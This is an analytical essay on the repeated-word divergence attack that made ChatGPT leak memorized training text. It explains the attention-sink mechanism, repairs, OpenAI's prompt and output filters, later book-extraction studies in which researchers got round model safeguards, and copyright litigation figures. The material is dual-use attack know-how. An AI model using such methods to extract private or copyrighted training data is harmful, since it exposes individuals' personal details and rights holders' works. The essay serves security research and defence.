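*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) bases its explanation on a quirk of ordinary text processing. In many language models, the first token of a text receives far more attention than its content warrants, even if it is an uninformative word or a special token. Researchers call such a position an attention sink.

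Attention sinks seem to be useful. Because the attention weights must add up to 1, a layer can't ignore every token. When no earlier token is relevant, it can put most of the weight on the first token, whose value contributes very little to the result. *Why do LLMs Attend to First Token?* proposes that this keeps the model from mixing too much information between positions, which would make all the hidden states alike. In its tests on Google's Gemma 7B, a beginning-of-sequence token slowed the spread of changes through the network.

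Yona and colleagues worked out how a sink forms, mainly in Llama 2 7B:

1. The first attention layer marks the first token. It has no direct signal for absolute position, so it relies on an indirect one. In this layer a token's query hardly matches its own key, so the token mostly attends to others. The first token has no others before it and can only attend to itself, which gives it a distinctive output.
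2. In the next layer, one or two "sink neurons" respond to this mark by adding very large numbers to the hidden state.
3. The enlarged hidden state attracts attention in the layers that follow, and the first position becomes a sink.

After the first attention layer, a single neuron in Llama 2 perfectly separates first tokens from all others. It does this for any token in first position, whether or not it is the beginning-of-sequence token.

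According to *Let That Sink In* (He and Liu, 2025), later layers have to maintain the sink. When He and Liu halved the attention to the sink token in every layer, the sink disappeared. The early layers therefore start the process but can't complete it alone. This complicates the account a little but doesn't contradict the claim that the sink neurons are necessary.

### How a run of copies passes for a first token

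The weakness is in the first step, where Llama 2's first layer detects whether a token has different tokens before it. This is usually a reliable sign of whether the token comes first, but not when the preceding tokens are nearly all the same.

When the model reaches the 800th "poem", every token it can attend to is also "poem", except for the few in the prompt. In the first layer, these repeated tokens all have the same value vector, so their weighted average is that same vector, whatever the weights. The attention output is therefore almost the same as if a single "poem" were the whole text. This output carries the mark of a first token, which activates the sink neurons, so a long stretch of tokens turns into attention sinks instead of only the first.

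The measurements fit this description. Yona and colleagues compared the first attention layer's output for a token on its own with its output for the same token at the end of a short prefix and up to 500 copies. For "cat", "dog", "the" and "bla", the difference became very small. After the sink neurons, the hidden states grew with the number of copies until they were close in size to that of the beginning-of-sequence token and far larger than the average for lines of Shakespeare. In later layers, a run of "the" received about as much attention as the first token of a normal sentence.

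They also prove a theorem about two sequences. Sₙ consists of k fixed prompt tokens followed by n copies of a token x, and S* consists of x alone. As n grows without limit, the hidden state at the last position of Sₙ converges to the hidden state of x in S*. The model can then no longer distinguish the two sequences.

The proof for one layer is short. Let v be the value of x. If x stands alone, the attention output is exactly v. At the end of the long sequence, the output is

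v + a₁(v₁ − v) + … + aₖ(vₖ − v)

where v₁ to vₖ are the values of the prompt tokens and a₁ to aₖ are their weights. The copies contribute nothing to the difference, because they all have the value v. Since attention scores have an upper and a lower limit, no position can keep more than a fixed multiple of 1/n of the weight, and a fixed number of prompt tokens ends up with almost none. In deeper layers, the earliest copies still differ from a lone x, because the prompt makes up much of the text before them. But these copies also become a vanishing share of the sequence, so the argument carries over.

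This would explain why the model stops repeating. The instruction to keep repeating made another "poem" likely, but that instruction no longer has any influence. A text that has just begun with "poem" could continue in many ways, and a second "poem" is an unlikely one.

The theorem also refines the boundary hypothesis. As the repetitions increase, the model's state approaches the one it would have after reading "poem" at the start of a text. This is close to a fresh start, except that the context still contains "poem". The sink neurons affect this state and that of a boundary token in the same way, so it makes sense that the two looked alike in LLaMA 7B. The influence of the word itself might explain why ChatGPT tended to produce literary text after "book" and "poem". Yona and colleagues published a LLaMA run that looks like a clear example. After the repeated word "company", the model described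 "a leading provider of innovative, high-quality, and cost-effective solutions", the kind of phrase that often follows "company" on business websites.

### How quickly the prompt fades

The theorem concerns an infinite run, but a simple calculation gives rough figures for realistic lengths. If every position gets the same score, a prompt of k tokens receives k / (k + n) of the attention after n copies of the repeated token. For a prompt of 20 tokens, this is 50% after 20 copies, 7.4% after 250 and 2% after 1,000.

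Real models don't give every position the same score. A layer that prefers to attend to different tokens will favour the prompt, because the prompt contains the only different tokens there are. If each prompt token gets w times the weight of a copy, the prompt's share becomes kw / (kw + n). The last column of this table assumes w = 20:

| Copies | Prompt's share, equal weights | Prompt's share, 20 times the weight |
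|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 95% |
| 250 | 7.4% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 29% |
| 4,000 | 0.5% | 9% |

The weight of 20 is only an illustration, but it shows why the breaking point can vary so much. A model that gives its prompt more weight can process far more copies of the token before it breaks, though not an unlimited number.

Dilution cannot be the whole explanation, however, because it equally affects words that span several tokens. The word "bites" is two tokens in Llama 2, "bit" and "es". Repeating it 500 times adds 1,000 tokens after the prompt, so with equal weights the prompt's share falls to 2%, just as it does after 1,000 copies of a single-token word. Yet the instruct model could repeat two-token words thousands of times without trouble.

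The longer word is protected because its tokens differ from each other. At the last "es", half of the positions contain "bit", so the attention output is a mixture of two values. More repeats don't change the mixture, so it never approaches the output for a lone "es", and the first layer doesn't mark the position as a beginning. Every earlier "es" is also followed by "bit", so the recent text is enough to predict the next token, and losing much of the prompt's influence does little harm.

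This reasoning follows from the theorem, but Yona and colleagues do not report testing it directly on whole words. The rule may also have exceptions. According to the website Starlog, security researchers at Dropbox later destabilized GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with repeated input that was not limited to single tokens.

### Removing and repairing the sink neurons

The evidence so far shows that repeated tokens and first tokens look alike inside the model. To test whether the same neurons enlarge the hidden states of both, Yona and colleagues listed the neurons that contributed most to this effect in the beginning-of-sequence token. They then ablated these neurons by setting their output to zero. If the hidden states of repeated tokens also shrank, they counted the neurons as sink neurons.

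The ablation worked in four models, and it took only one or two neurons out of the many thousands in each. It shrank the hidden states of both the true first token and the repeated tokens, which is much better evidence of a shared cause than a resemblance between two measurements. The number of repeats needed to produce a false sink differed widely:

| Model | Kind of model | Repeats needed | Sink neurons |
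|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | base model | 450 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | base model | 1,000 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | post-trained | 1,200 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | post-trained | 4,000 | 2 |

Both base and post-trained models have the mechanism, so post-training evidently doesn't remove it. The two post-trained models needed more repeats, but they come from different families and generations, and four models are too few to tell whether post-training contributed to the difference.

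Yona and colleagues designed a repair that keeps the sink at the first token, which the model needs, and prevents sinks at all other positions. Switching off the sink neurons altogether would remove the first-token sink too. While the model reads a prompt, their code records how active the sink neuron is at the second token, where there is normally no sink. It then sets the neuron to this value at every later position, including those of newly generated tokens.

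In the published example, the repaired LLaMA 7B kept writing "company" as instructed, so the false sink helps cause the divergence rather than just accompanying it. However, the study shows only a few sample outputs and gives no success rate across many words and prompts.

Yona and colleagues also checked whether the repair harms other abilities, using five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. These are the changes in score, in percentage points:

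| Test | LLaMA 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| AI2-ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

The paper calls the differences negligible, which seems fair for the two LLaMA models, apart from one drop of almost two points. The claim is less convincing for Mistral, which did slightly worse on all five tests. The table gives no margins of error, so it's hard to say whether Mistral's decline is real or due to chance.

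### Tokens and models that do not fit

Some tokens don't produce attention sinks when repeated. When Yona and colleagues tested the six tokens of the phrase "Another one bites the dust" in Llama 2, three of them, "Another", "bit" and "dust", did not. The theorem applies to every token, so these three should also converge eventually, but it doesn't specify how soon. They may need more copies than the researchers used, or something else in the network may prevent the sink neurons from responding. Yona and colleagues conclude only that other factors must be involved.

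Some tokens resisted the effect in Llama 2, and similarly, some single-token words worked far better than others in ChatGPT. But the ChatGPT ranking counted extracted training text, which depends on much more than whether a sink forms, so it doesn't show whether "know" did badly in ChatGPT for the same reason as "dust" in Llama 2.

Yona and colleagues found sink neurons in all four models, but the way the first attention layer detects a first token was unique to Llama 2. The other models must mark the position in some other way, which the study does not identify. The researchers' repair blocks the false sinks, but they say it does not remove the underlying weakness, which is that a transformer with causal masking gradually loses the ability to tell long runs of one token apart.

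The theorem also depends on how a model represents position. It covers methods that affect only the queries and keys, such as rotary position embedding (RoPE), which all the models in the study use. With RoPE, the 5th and the 500th "poem" start out with identical values. Older models such as GPT-2 instead add a different list of numbers to the token at each position, so the copies differ slightly and the proof does not apply as written. OpenAI has not disclosed which method gpt-3.5-turbo used.

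For ChatGPT itself, this explanation rests on an analogy with the open models. The instruct model's breaking point of about 250 repeats is well below the 450 to 4,000 that the open models needed, and only OpenAI could have looked for sink neurons in its models. The analogy is supported by the fact that it accounts for both main observations, the collapse with single tokens and the stability with longer words. It might also explain why the collapse is so steep. A neuron can stay almost inactive until its input reaches a certain level, so a gradual change in the first layer could have a fairly sudden effect in later layers.

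### Divergence in base models

Divergence does not seem to be a failure of the assistant persona, because models without one also diverge. For the 2025 version of their paper, Nasr and colleagues gave repetitive tasks to 12 open models, and all 12 diverged, some far more often than others. These are probably the 12 open models listed in the paper's description of its experiments, which range from GPT-2 to LLaMA 65B and are all base models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which has post-training, diverged in 44% of 3,750 runs, so the problem is not confined to one kind of model or one company.

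GPT-2 is probably among the 12, which is hard to reconcile with a single explanation because the theorem doesn't cover how GPT-2 represents position. But Nasr and colleagues define divergence broadly, and a weak model might meet their definition simply because sampling happened to pick a different token, so some of these cases may have nothing to do with attention sinks.

Base models also tend to diverge into less interesting text. In one LLaMA run published by Yona and colleagues, the model followed a string of "poem"s with a few general sentences about the United States in the 19th century, then repeated those sentences over and over. After 50 copies of "as", Pythia 12B wrote an introduction to 3D printing. The researchers matched it to a web page in Pythia's training data, but it paraphrases the page and would not count as memorized under the 50-token standard. In the larger tests by Nasr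 and colleagues, Pythia 1.4B and 6.9B produced memorized text in less than 0.05% of cases, and LLaMA 65B in less than 0.14%.

A model may therefore stop repeating the word because it processes the repeated word as if it were the start of a document, an explanation that does not involve the assistant persona. This does not explain why ChatGPT in particular then produced so much memorized text. Yona and colleagues list that as an open question, since they explain how repetition leads to divergence but not how divergence leads to memorized passages.

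## Why training text comes out, and what post-training had hidden

When a model stops repeating "poem", it has to write something else, but it doesn't have to copy its training data. LLaMA 7B stopped repeating without leaking any. ChatGPT's copying has three main candidate explanations, which could all be true. The model may write as if it were starting a new document, the training data may contain many copies of some passages, and the model may have been trained on that data several times.

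### Writing like a web page again

Base models normally copy some of their training text, and every open base model that Nasr and colleagues prompted with Wikipedia snippets did so. The divergence attack makes ChatGPT write web text instead of replies, and some of the web text that language models write is copied, so the attack may have no special effect on memory. Replies contain much less copied text, presumably because the answer to a particular user's question rarely matches an existing page. Nasr and colleagues similarly describe their aim as making the model "escape" its alignment training and return to predicting ordinary text.

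Models may also recall training text especially well at the start of a document. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a family of open models, cites earlier work in which recall was strongest when triggered by tokens at the very start of the input and weakened as the passage moved further in. Text that follows several hundred repetitions of "poem" is far from the start. But if the repetition puts the model in nearly the same state as a first token does, recall might be as strong there as at a real beginning, though this last step is a guess.

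The way a prompt begins also affects which kind of training data comes out. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) used the opening tokens of the chat format to extract post-training examples, rather than web pages, from the open model OLMo 2.

LLaMA is a problem for this explanation. LLaMA 7B had memorized plenty of text, some of which it emitted when prompted with Wikipedia snippets, and its attention queries during repetition resembled those at a boundary token, so it should have leaked at least occasionally. LLaMA 65B is even harder to explain. It copied almost as much as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct when prompted with Wikipedia snippets, but hardly ever in the repetition tests. A fresh start and a large store of memorized text are evidently not enough to make a model leak.

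The kind of text a model drifts into probably also matters. LLaMA's published "poem" run turned into a loop of bland sentences, whereas ChatGPT's "book" run turned into book blogs, which are full of author biographies and publishers' summaries that many sites copy. The reason for this difference is unknown.

### How much of the context survived

The subject of ChatGPT's output was loosely connected to the repeated word, which suggests that some of the context still influenced what the model generated. If a long run of one word worked exactly like a boundary token, the choice of word would not affect the text that followed.

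Nasr and colleagues describe the pattern but do not count how often each word led to each kind of text. A famous poem such as "The Raven" has so many copies on the web that it might turn up after any word. Measuring the repeated word's effect would require comparing how often the same subjects appear after many different words.

If the pattern is real, the reset was selective. ChatGPT stopped repeating the word and stopped sounding like an assistant, but the word still influenced the subject of what it wrote next. The theorem of Yona and colleagues could explain this. The pattern does not confirm the theorem, however, because the same thing would happen if the model kept treating the repeated word as context.

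The surviving subject might also explain part of why some words worked better than others. "Company", the most productive word, suggests business websites, which share a lot of standard wording, while "know" suggests no particular kind of page. This is speculation, and it doesn't explain why the letters "b" and "j" did nearly as well as "company".

In any case, copying doesn't require a complete reset. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, tested whether other text in front of a passage prevents a model from recalling it. They took 50,000 random web passages from The Pile and gave three open post-trained models the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of each. They then calculated the probability of the true next 32 tokens, and counted a passage as extractable if

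log P(x | p) > −16

where p is the beginning and x the continuation. This corresponds to an average probability of about 61% per token, or roughly one chance in nine million for all 32 together. That sounds tiny, but an attacker who can generate millions of samples could expect to find such a passage.

The researchers repeated the measurement with a related document before the passage, and again with an unrelated one. The largest group of extractable passages stayed extractable in all three conditions, and this group grew when the model was given longer beginnings. Most of the passages that changed status were close to the threshold. The hundreds of "poem"s may therefore have made little difference once ChatGPT had happened to write the first few dozen tokens of a well-memorized passage.

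### Many copies and many passes

Duplication helps explain which passages come out. Nasr and colleagues found that passages with more copies in The Pile were easier to extract, and also easier to complete from their true beginnings. *Position* (2025), which argues that privacy research focuses too much on memorization, also says that exact extraction usually requires a fair amount of repetition in the data. But the developers of LLaMA and Pythia trained them on much of the same web text, so duplication alone can't explain why ChatGPT leaked so much more.

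Nasr and colleagues speculate that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on the same data many times. A company with millions of users can save money by running a smaller model, and can make up for the smaller size by training it for longer. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens, outperforms a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion. Good web text is limited, so longer training eventually means repeating it. Each full pass through the data is called an epoch. The model processes every duplicate again in each epoch, which is how GPT-2 came to process the random string about 120 times.

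To test this explanation, Nasr and colleagues used models that another team had trained for different numbers of epochs on parts of C4, a public collection of web text. They extracted a larger fraction of the training set from models trained for more epochs. This supports the explanation, but the comparison may exaggerate the effect. The other team had matched the total amount of training to the size of the model, so more epochs probably meant a smaller training set, and the same amount of extracted text is a larger fraction of a smaller set.

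An experiment in *FictionalQA* avoids this difficulty by training models on invented documents and testing whether they could produce the last 50 tokens of each one exactly. Before this training, the models almost never could, but the strongest ones eventually memorized all the endings. The success rate on similar documents held out of the training stayed near zero throughout. This shows that repeated passes can cause exact recall. However, the experiment used only a small amount of extra training on few documents, and OpenAI has not disclosed how many passes gpt-3.5-turbo made over its training data.

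### The same passages in two models

The most informative experiment in the 2023 paper did not involve repetition at all. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether ChatGPT would complete memorized passages if it received their true beginnings. Such a test of discoverable memorization needs known training text, and the divergence attack had just supplied some. The researchers proceeded as follows:

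1. They took the 1,000 longest memorized passages that the attack had extracted from gpt-3.5-turbo.
2. They cut off the last 50 tokens of each passage.
3. They gave gpt-3.5-turbo the remaining text as an ordinary prompt and had it generate 50 tokens.
4. They compared these tokens with the true ending.
5. They repeated the test on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct with the same 1,000 passages.

| Model | Exact ending | Exact or nearly exact ending |
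|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 75% | 84% |

The last column also counts near-copies, which may differ from the original by about five tokens or words. In tests on OLMo 2, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that the combined probability of slightly altered copies was often much higher than that of the exact text. Here, the gap between the models is very large whether or not near-copies are counted.

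The chat model's 3.5% can't measure how much it had memorized, because every passage in the test came from its own output. Its parameters still contained the text, but ordinary requests rarely retrieved it.

The instruct model's 75% helps identify where the text came from. OpenAI had probably post-trained the two models on different data, so passages that both had memorized most likely came from their shared original training. The GPT-2 researchers had wondered in 2020 whether further training might erase memorized text, but it had not erased these passages. Nasr and colleagues point out that forgetting can take several epochs, whereas post-training is often far shorter than the original training.

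Anyone who tested ChatGPT for privacy risks with ordinary completions would therefore have concluded that it had memorized very little. The same test on its base model would probably have revealed the memorization, but only OpenAI had access to that model.

The experiment does not show how much memorized text post-training erased, because it tested only passages that ChatGPT could still recite. If post-training had erased others, the attack could not have extracted them, and they would never have entered the sample. The results therefore do not establish that the whole base model survived post-training intact.

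The 75% is also a poor estimate for memorized text in general. The researchers chose the longest passages, which had long beginnings that made them easier to complete. Some of the successes may not be exact recall. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) cites research showing that models can sometimes complete a text word for word without having seen it in that form. A model could complete an alphabetical list of countries this way, for example.

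Reciting training text is also only one of the things a model can do. Developers could thoroughly change how a model answers questions and which requests it declines, and the model could still retain every licence agreement word for word.

### What the chat format does to the test

The comparison has another weakness, which is that only one of the two models used the chat format. For the instruct model, the test depends on

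P(x | p)

which is the probability of the ending x straight after the beginning p. For gpt-3.5-turbo, it depends on

P(x | user's turn containing p, assistant label)

These probabilities can be very different even for a single model, since no assistant label interrupted the passage on the original web page.

Satvaty and colleagues tested this directly by putting their passages into each model's chat template, the standard arrangement of labels around the turns. This alone substantially lowered the measured memorization for all three models, whatever the length of the beginning they were given, although the models' parameters were unchanged. The researchers left the template out of their main experiments because it would have made the results harder to interpret. Their models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters and come from developers other than OpenAI, so the result makes it likely that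 the format accounts for some of ChatGPT's gap but doesn't show how much.

Nasr and colleagues attribute the chat model's low score of 3.5% to alignment. This is probably right in a broad sense, but the score could result from a habit of replying, a trained tendency to avoid reciting, or both. Neither involves any loss of memorized text.

### Open models before and after post-training

Open models let researchers compare a base model with the assistant built from it, which was impossible for ChatGPT. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B at three stages: Meta's base model, a version trained further on example responses, and a version that was also trained on preferences and rewards. The last two are from the Tulu family.

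| Stage | Web passages | Book passages | Creative writing | Requested quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.4 | 16.0 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| After example responses | 22.1 | 1.8 | 15.0 | 30.0 |
| After full post-training | 19.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 28.0 |

For web and book passages, the researchers gave the model the beginning and measured the percentage of cases in which its continuation reproduced more than half of the true one in the right order. The creative writing score measures how many sequences of 11 consecutive units of text in the model's stories, poems and speeches also occur in The Pile. For the last column, the researchers asked for a named poem or the opening of a named book, all in the public domain, and counted the cases in which the model got more than half of the requested text right.

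Post-training reduced the copying of web passages by about 40% and of book passages by over 90%. Yet the finished assistant was slightly better than the base model at producing a text on request. If post-training had erased memorized literature wholesale, this score should have fallen too. But a base model is bad at following requests and may have memorized more than its score of 26.5 reflects, so the similar scores could hide some real loss.

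Another experiment by Chen and colleagues distinguishes more clearly between what a model has memorized and what it reproduces. They trained the finished assistant further so that a line in the system message could allow or discourage copying. The model reproduced 16.1% of the web passages and 27.5% of the requested quotations when copying was allowed, compared with 7.6% and 10.5% when it was discouraged. Both results come from the same parameters, so the lower scores can't be due to text having been erased from the model.

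*Memorization* (2025), a study of how well models recall whole books, found an even sharper contrast in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Meta's post-trained version reproduced hardly any text from the test books, but its recall of five books rose noticeably after a little further training. The same training made little difference to the base model, which suggests that the training restored access to the books rather than teaching them. The study concludes that post-training mainly changes how a model interacts with users and has much less effect on what it has memorized. Commercial models seem to behave similarly. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that, after fine-tuning, models reproduced a share of a book's words that was between 2.5 and over 15 times that of OpenAI's standard GPT-4o.

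The best evidence of real forgetting comes from models that write code. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) tested such models before and after fine-tuning on new code. After three epochs, the researchers could no longer extract about 30% of the samples they had extracted before. Most of the drop came early, and then the rate levelled off. Software licences were affected most. StarCoder2-3B had memorized 68.55% of the licences in the test before fine-tuning and 6.45% afterward.

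This need not contradict the other studies, because an extraction test can't distinguish a model that no longer stores a licence from one that has become less likely to write it. ChatGPT failed to complete over 90% of the passages it had definitely memorized. The figures for the code models should therefore be read as an upper limit on what fine-tuning erased from the tested samples.

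## What companies changed, and what later models do

Repeated-word prompts made ChatGPT emit memorized text that post-training had hidden but not erased. OpenAI could block the prompts or change the model, and blocking them was far easier.

### Exploits and vulnerabilities

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a particular way of using it. The team that published the divergence attack illustrated the difference with a common web programming mistake, which is to build database commands by pasting in whatever visitors type. If a visitor types a command to delete the list of users where the site expects a name, the database may run it. The pasting is the vulnerability, and the visitor's input is the exploit. The site's owner could block any input containing "drop table", the command for deleting a table, but attackers could still use the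 same flaw to send other commands.

The exploit was asking ChatGPT to repeat a word. The researchers saw two vulnerabilities behind it: language models can diverge, and they memorize training text. They thought OpenAI could easily block the exploit by training the model to refuse endless repetition, or by filtering out text that repeats a word many times. But the memorized text would still be in the model, and an attacker might find another prompt that retrieves it.

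Removing the vulnerabilities is much harder. A company can reduce memorization by taking duplicates out of the training data, but it then has to retrain the model, and some memorized text will remain. Divergence may be easier to fix, because a change that Yona and colleagues tested on open models kept one of them repeating its word. However, that change doesn't remove the memorized text.

Unlike a website flaw that lets strangers control a database, memorization is sometimes useful. People want a model to be able to recite a famous poem or the standard text of a software licence, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that memorization may also help with tasks that depend on recalling knowledge. Developers therefore can't treat all memorized text as a flaw, and have to decide which passages a model should never reproduce.

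### What OpenAI blocked

In December 2023, soon after the paper came out, ChatGPT began flagging requests to repeat a word forever as violations of OpenAI's terms of service and content policy, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever'*.

OpenAI also introduced a filter that rejected prompts containing many copies of one token. Breitenbach and Wood (2024) were studying OpenAI's models for Dropbox, which uses them in its products. In *Bye Bye Bye*, they describe the filter as the first safeguard against repeated tokens they had observed. They date it once to the time of the paper's release and once to some time afterwards, but it was rejecting their prompts by 4 January 2024. Later that month they told OpenAI that the filter was incomplete and that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could still emit training text. OpenAI patched the gap within days.

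After hearing from Dropbox, OpenAI also set a time limit on long-running requests. Endless repetition uses a lot of computing power, so a ban on requests for it would make sense even for a model with nothing to leak. In one test, GPT-4 wrote more than 10,700 tokens of a repeated phrase in under ten minutes without diverging, and Breitenbach and Wood estimated that the full reply might have taken half an hour.

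A prompt filter works outside the model. If it rejects a prompt, the model never receives it, so a test through OpenAI's service can't show whether the model itself has changed. The filter also protects only the service that runs it. Breitenbach and Wood warn that organizations running open models on their own computers have to provide their own defences.

Nasr and colleagues found what seems to be another filter, which checks the model's output instead of the prompt. They gave OpenAI's models the titles and opening lines of articles that the *New York Times* had cited in its copyright lawsuit against the company. When gpt-3.5-turbo began to reproduce one of these articles, it stopped after a few tokens. The researchers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 lacked this check and reproduced many of the articles.

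An output filter can catch a copied passage whatever prompt produced it, as long as the passage is on its list of texts to look for. A company can compile such a list from a lawsuit, but it would struggle to list every email signature and forum post in its training data. The people whose details came out in the divergence attack had not sued anyone, and most of them probably did not know that the model had memorized anything about them.

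In their 2025 version, Nasr and colleagues describe their original attack as patched and the general problem of divergence as unsolved.

### Frequent divergence, little copying

When the researchers discovered the attack, it didn't work on any of the other commercial models they tried. They later tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released after the 2023 paper. It diverged in 44% of runs, but only 0.35% of the tokens in those runs were copied text, which came from 23 training documents.

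The Gemini test cost $113, so each document cost almost five dollars. The $200 spent on ChatGPT bought 27,171 passages at less than a cent each. (The units differ, since one document can contain several passages, but that hardly affects a gap this large.)

How much an attacker obtains depends on how often the model diverges and how much of the text after that point is copied. Gemini diverged often, but little of the text that followed was copied. The open models were similar. Pythia 1.4B diverged 85.3% of the time but almost never produced memorized text. OPT 1.3B, which is nearly the same size, diverged 32.3% of the time, so size alone doesn't determine how often a model diverges. The 12 open models tested, listed in an appendix to the paper, don't include GPT-2, so the test provides no GPT-2 result that conflicts with the attention-sink explanation. OPT's result may conflict with it, because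 OPT, like GPT-2, adds position information directly to each token.

These results support treating divergence and memorization as separate vulnerabilities. They also make informal demonstrations with newer chatbots hard to judge. A model that stops repeating a word and starts writing something strange has diverged, but the privacy implications remain unclear until somebody compares the output with a large collection of web text.

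Gemini's copying rate of 0.35% isn't unusual for a language model producing web-like text. When Nasr and colleagues gave nine open base models random snippets of Wikipedia, the copied share of the output ranged from 0.09% to 1.4%. Gemini may have drifted into ordinary web text, some of which it had memorized. Testing this would require Gemini's copying rate for normal prompts, which the paper doesn't give. The 0.35% may also be too low, since Google could have trained Gemini on text that the reference collection lacks. Either way, ChatGPT's rate of about 3% looks unusually high.

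Resistance to one exploit is a poor guide to a model's general behaviour. The original attack failed on GPT-4, but a small test with 1,000 Wikipedia snippets gave no sign that GPT-4 copied less than gpt-3.5-turbo. Memorized text made up 0.60% of GPT-4's output and 0.08% of gpt-3.5-turbo's. The ratio is very uncertain, because only about ten of GPT-4's outputs and about three of gpt-3.5-turbo's contained any copied text.

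### Whole books from 2025 models

Memorization clearly outlived the repeated-word exploit. In August and September 2025, the researchers behind *Extracting books from production language models* tried to recover published books from four commercial models, using a method that has nothing to do with repeating a word. These are their best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Researchers had to get round safeguards |
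|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | no |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | no |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | yes |

The score counts only long, continuous stretches of text that match the book almost word for word. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the longest such stretch in the study was 9,070 words, compared with a little over 4,000 characters for the longest passage in the 2023 study. The books were cheap to recover from the models that needed no special treatment, at $2.44 for Gemini and $8.16 for Grok.

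Harry Potter is an extreme case. The researchers mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had heavily memorized, according to an earlier study. They tried eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% or less. They obtained nearly all of two copyrighted books and two older ones from Claude. The study therefore shows that a commercial model can contain an entire book, but not that it contains most books.

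The percentages don't rank the four companies either. The researchers used different settings for each model, choosing those that recovered the most text, and they don't claim to have found the maximum. GPT-4.1's low score is particularly hard to interpret because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. The 4% measures how much it wrote before refusing, and the model could have memorized little else of the book or all of it.

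This kind of extraction poses a different risk from the divergence attack. The researchers knew which books they wanted and had copies to compare with the output. An attacker who used the repeated-word prompt couldn't choose what came out, but could get a stranger's phone number. A publisher would worry more about someone extracting a chosen book, and a private individual about the model revealing personal details.

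The researchers informed the four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days, as Nasr's team had done with OpenAI. The method still worked on some of the systems when that period ended on 9 December. By then, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat application, though the study doesn't link the removal to the findings. All four companies have since released newer models, so the percentages describe the 2025 systems.

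### The dispute over how often copying happens

These experiments show what a determined person can extract, but courts also want to know how often a model copies in normal use. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and a federal court in New York has combined the case with lawsuits from authors and other publishers. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, an exception in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

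According to *Extracting books from production language models*, US courts had decided two similar cases by January 2026. In both, the court found that training a language model can be fair use, with limitations, and noted that the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their works. Evidence of copied output might therefore change the result in a later case.

A German court went further in a case that GEMA, a music rights organization, brought against OpenAI. It found that both the output and the memorized text inside the model can infringe copyright. On that view, an output filter would not be enough, because the model would contain an illegal copy even if nobody ever saw it. The ruling was under appeal when the book study appeared.

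#### The 20 million conversations

The New York case has produced unusually detailed evidence about ordinary use. The news publishers asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search these and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' works. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, explains that the court refused because conversations without copied text can also inform the fair use question by showing whether people use ChatGPT as a substitute for the originals. In January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order to produce the whole sample, with personal details removed.

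OpenAI's expert then searched the sample and found 24 instances of "regurgitation", the usual term in these lawsuits for verbatim copying. That is about one in 830,000 conversations, or 0.00012%. OpenAI cited the figure in September 2026, when it asked the judge to decide the case without a trial, and again in a brief of 23 October. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarizes that brief. In the related case brought by book authors, OpenAI claims that at most 0.00007% of conversations contained text from their works, typically a few dozen words, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026).

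Rijo reports that the publishers' own experts found similar rates, from 0.00011% for the *Times* down to 0.000002% for *The Intercept*, a news site. The lower figure must be a share of something other than the 20 million conversations, because 0.000002% of them is less than half a conversation. Rijo also reports that the longest copied passages were 29 and 43 words. The 29-word passage would probably fall below the 2023 study's 50-token threshold.

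The publishers' experts got larger figures when they tried to make the models copy. They used more than 250 million prompts, some on models that OpenAI had never released. These prompts produced parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works in the case, and on average less than 4.4% of each. The publishers are suing over 10.8 million works. If the 2.6% refers to all of them, it could represent up to 280,000 articles.

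#### Why both sides can be right

OpenAI's count measures how often copying happens in ordinary use of ChatGPT, when few people are trying to extract a newspaper article, while the publishers' test measures how much someone can obtain on purpose. Nasr and colleagues found the same kind of gap in 2023 between ordinary prompts and the divergence attack.

A low rate can also mean many copies in total. Lee describes the 20 million conversations as 0.5% of those OpenAI has kept, which would make about 4 billion. At the same rate, the full set would contain around 4,800 instances. Elsewhere Lee puts the total number of conversations in the tens of billions, which would make the number of instances several times higher. Both estimates assume that the sample is representative.

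The 24 instances probably also undercount ChatGPT's copying as a whole, because the search was presumably for the publishers' articles. A conversation in which ChatGPT recited a software licence would not have counted.

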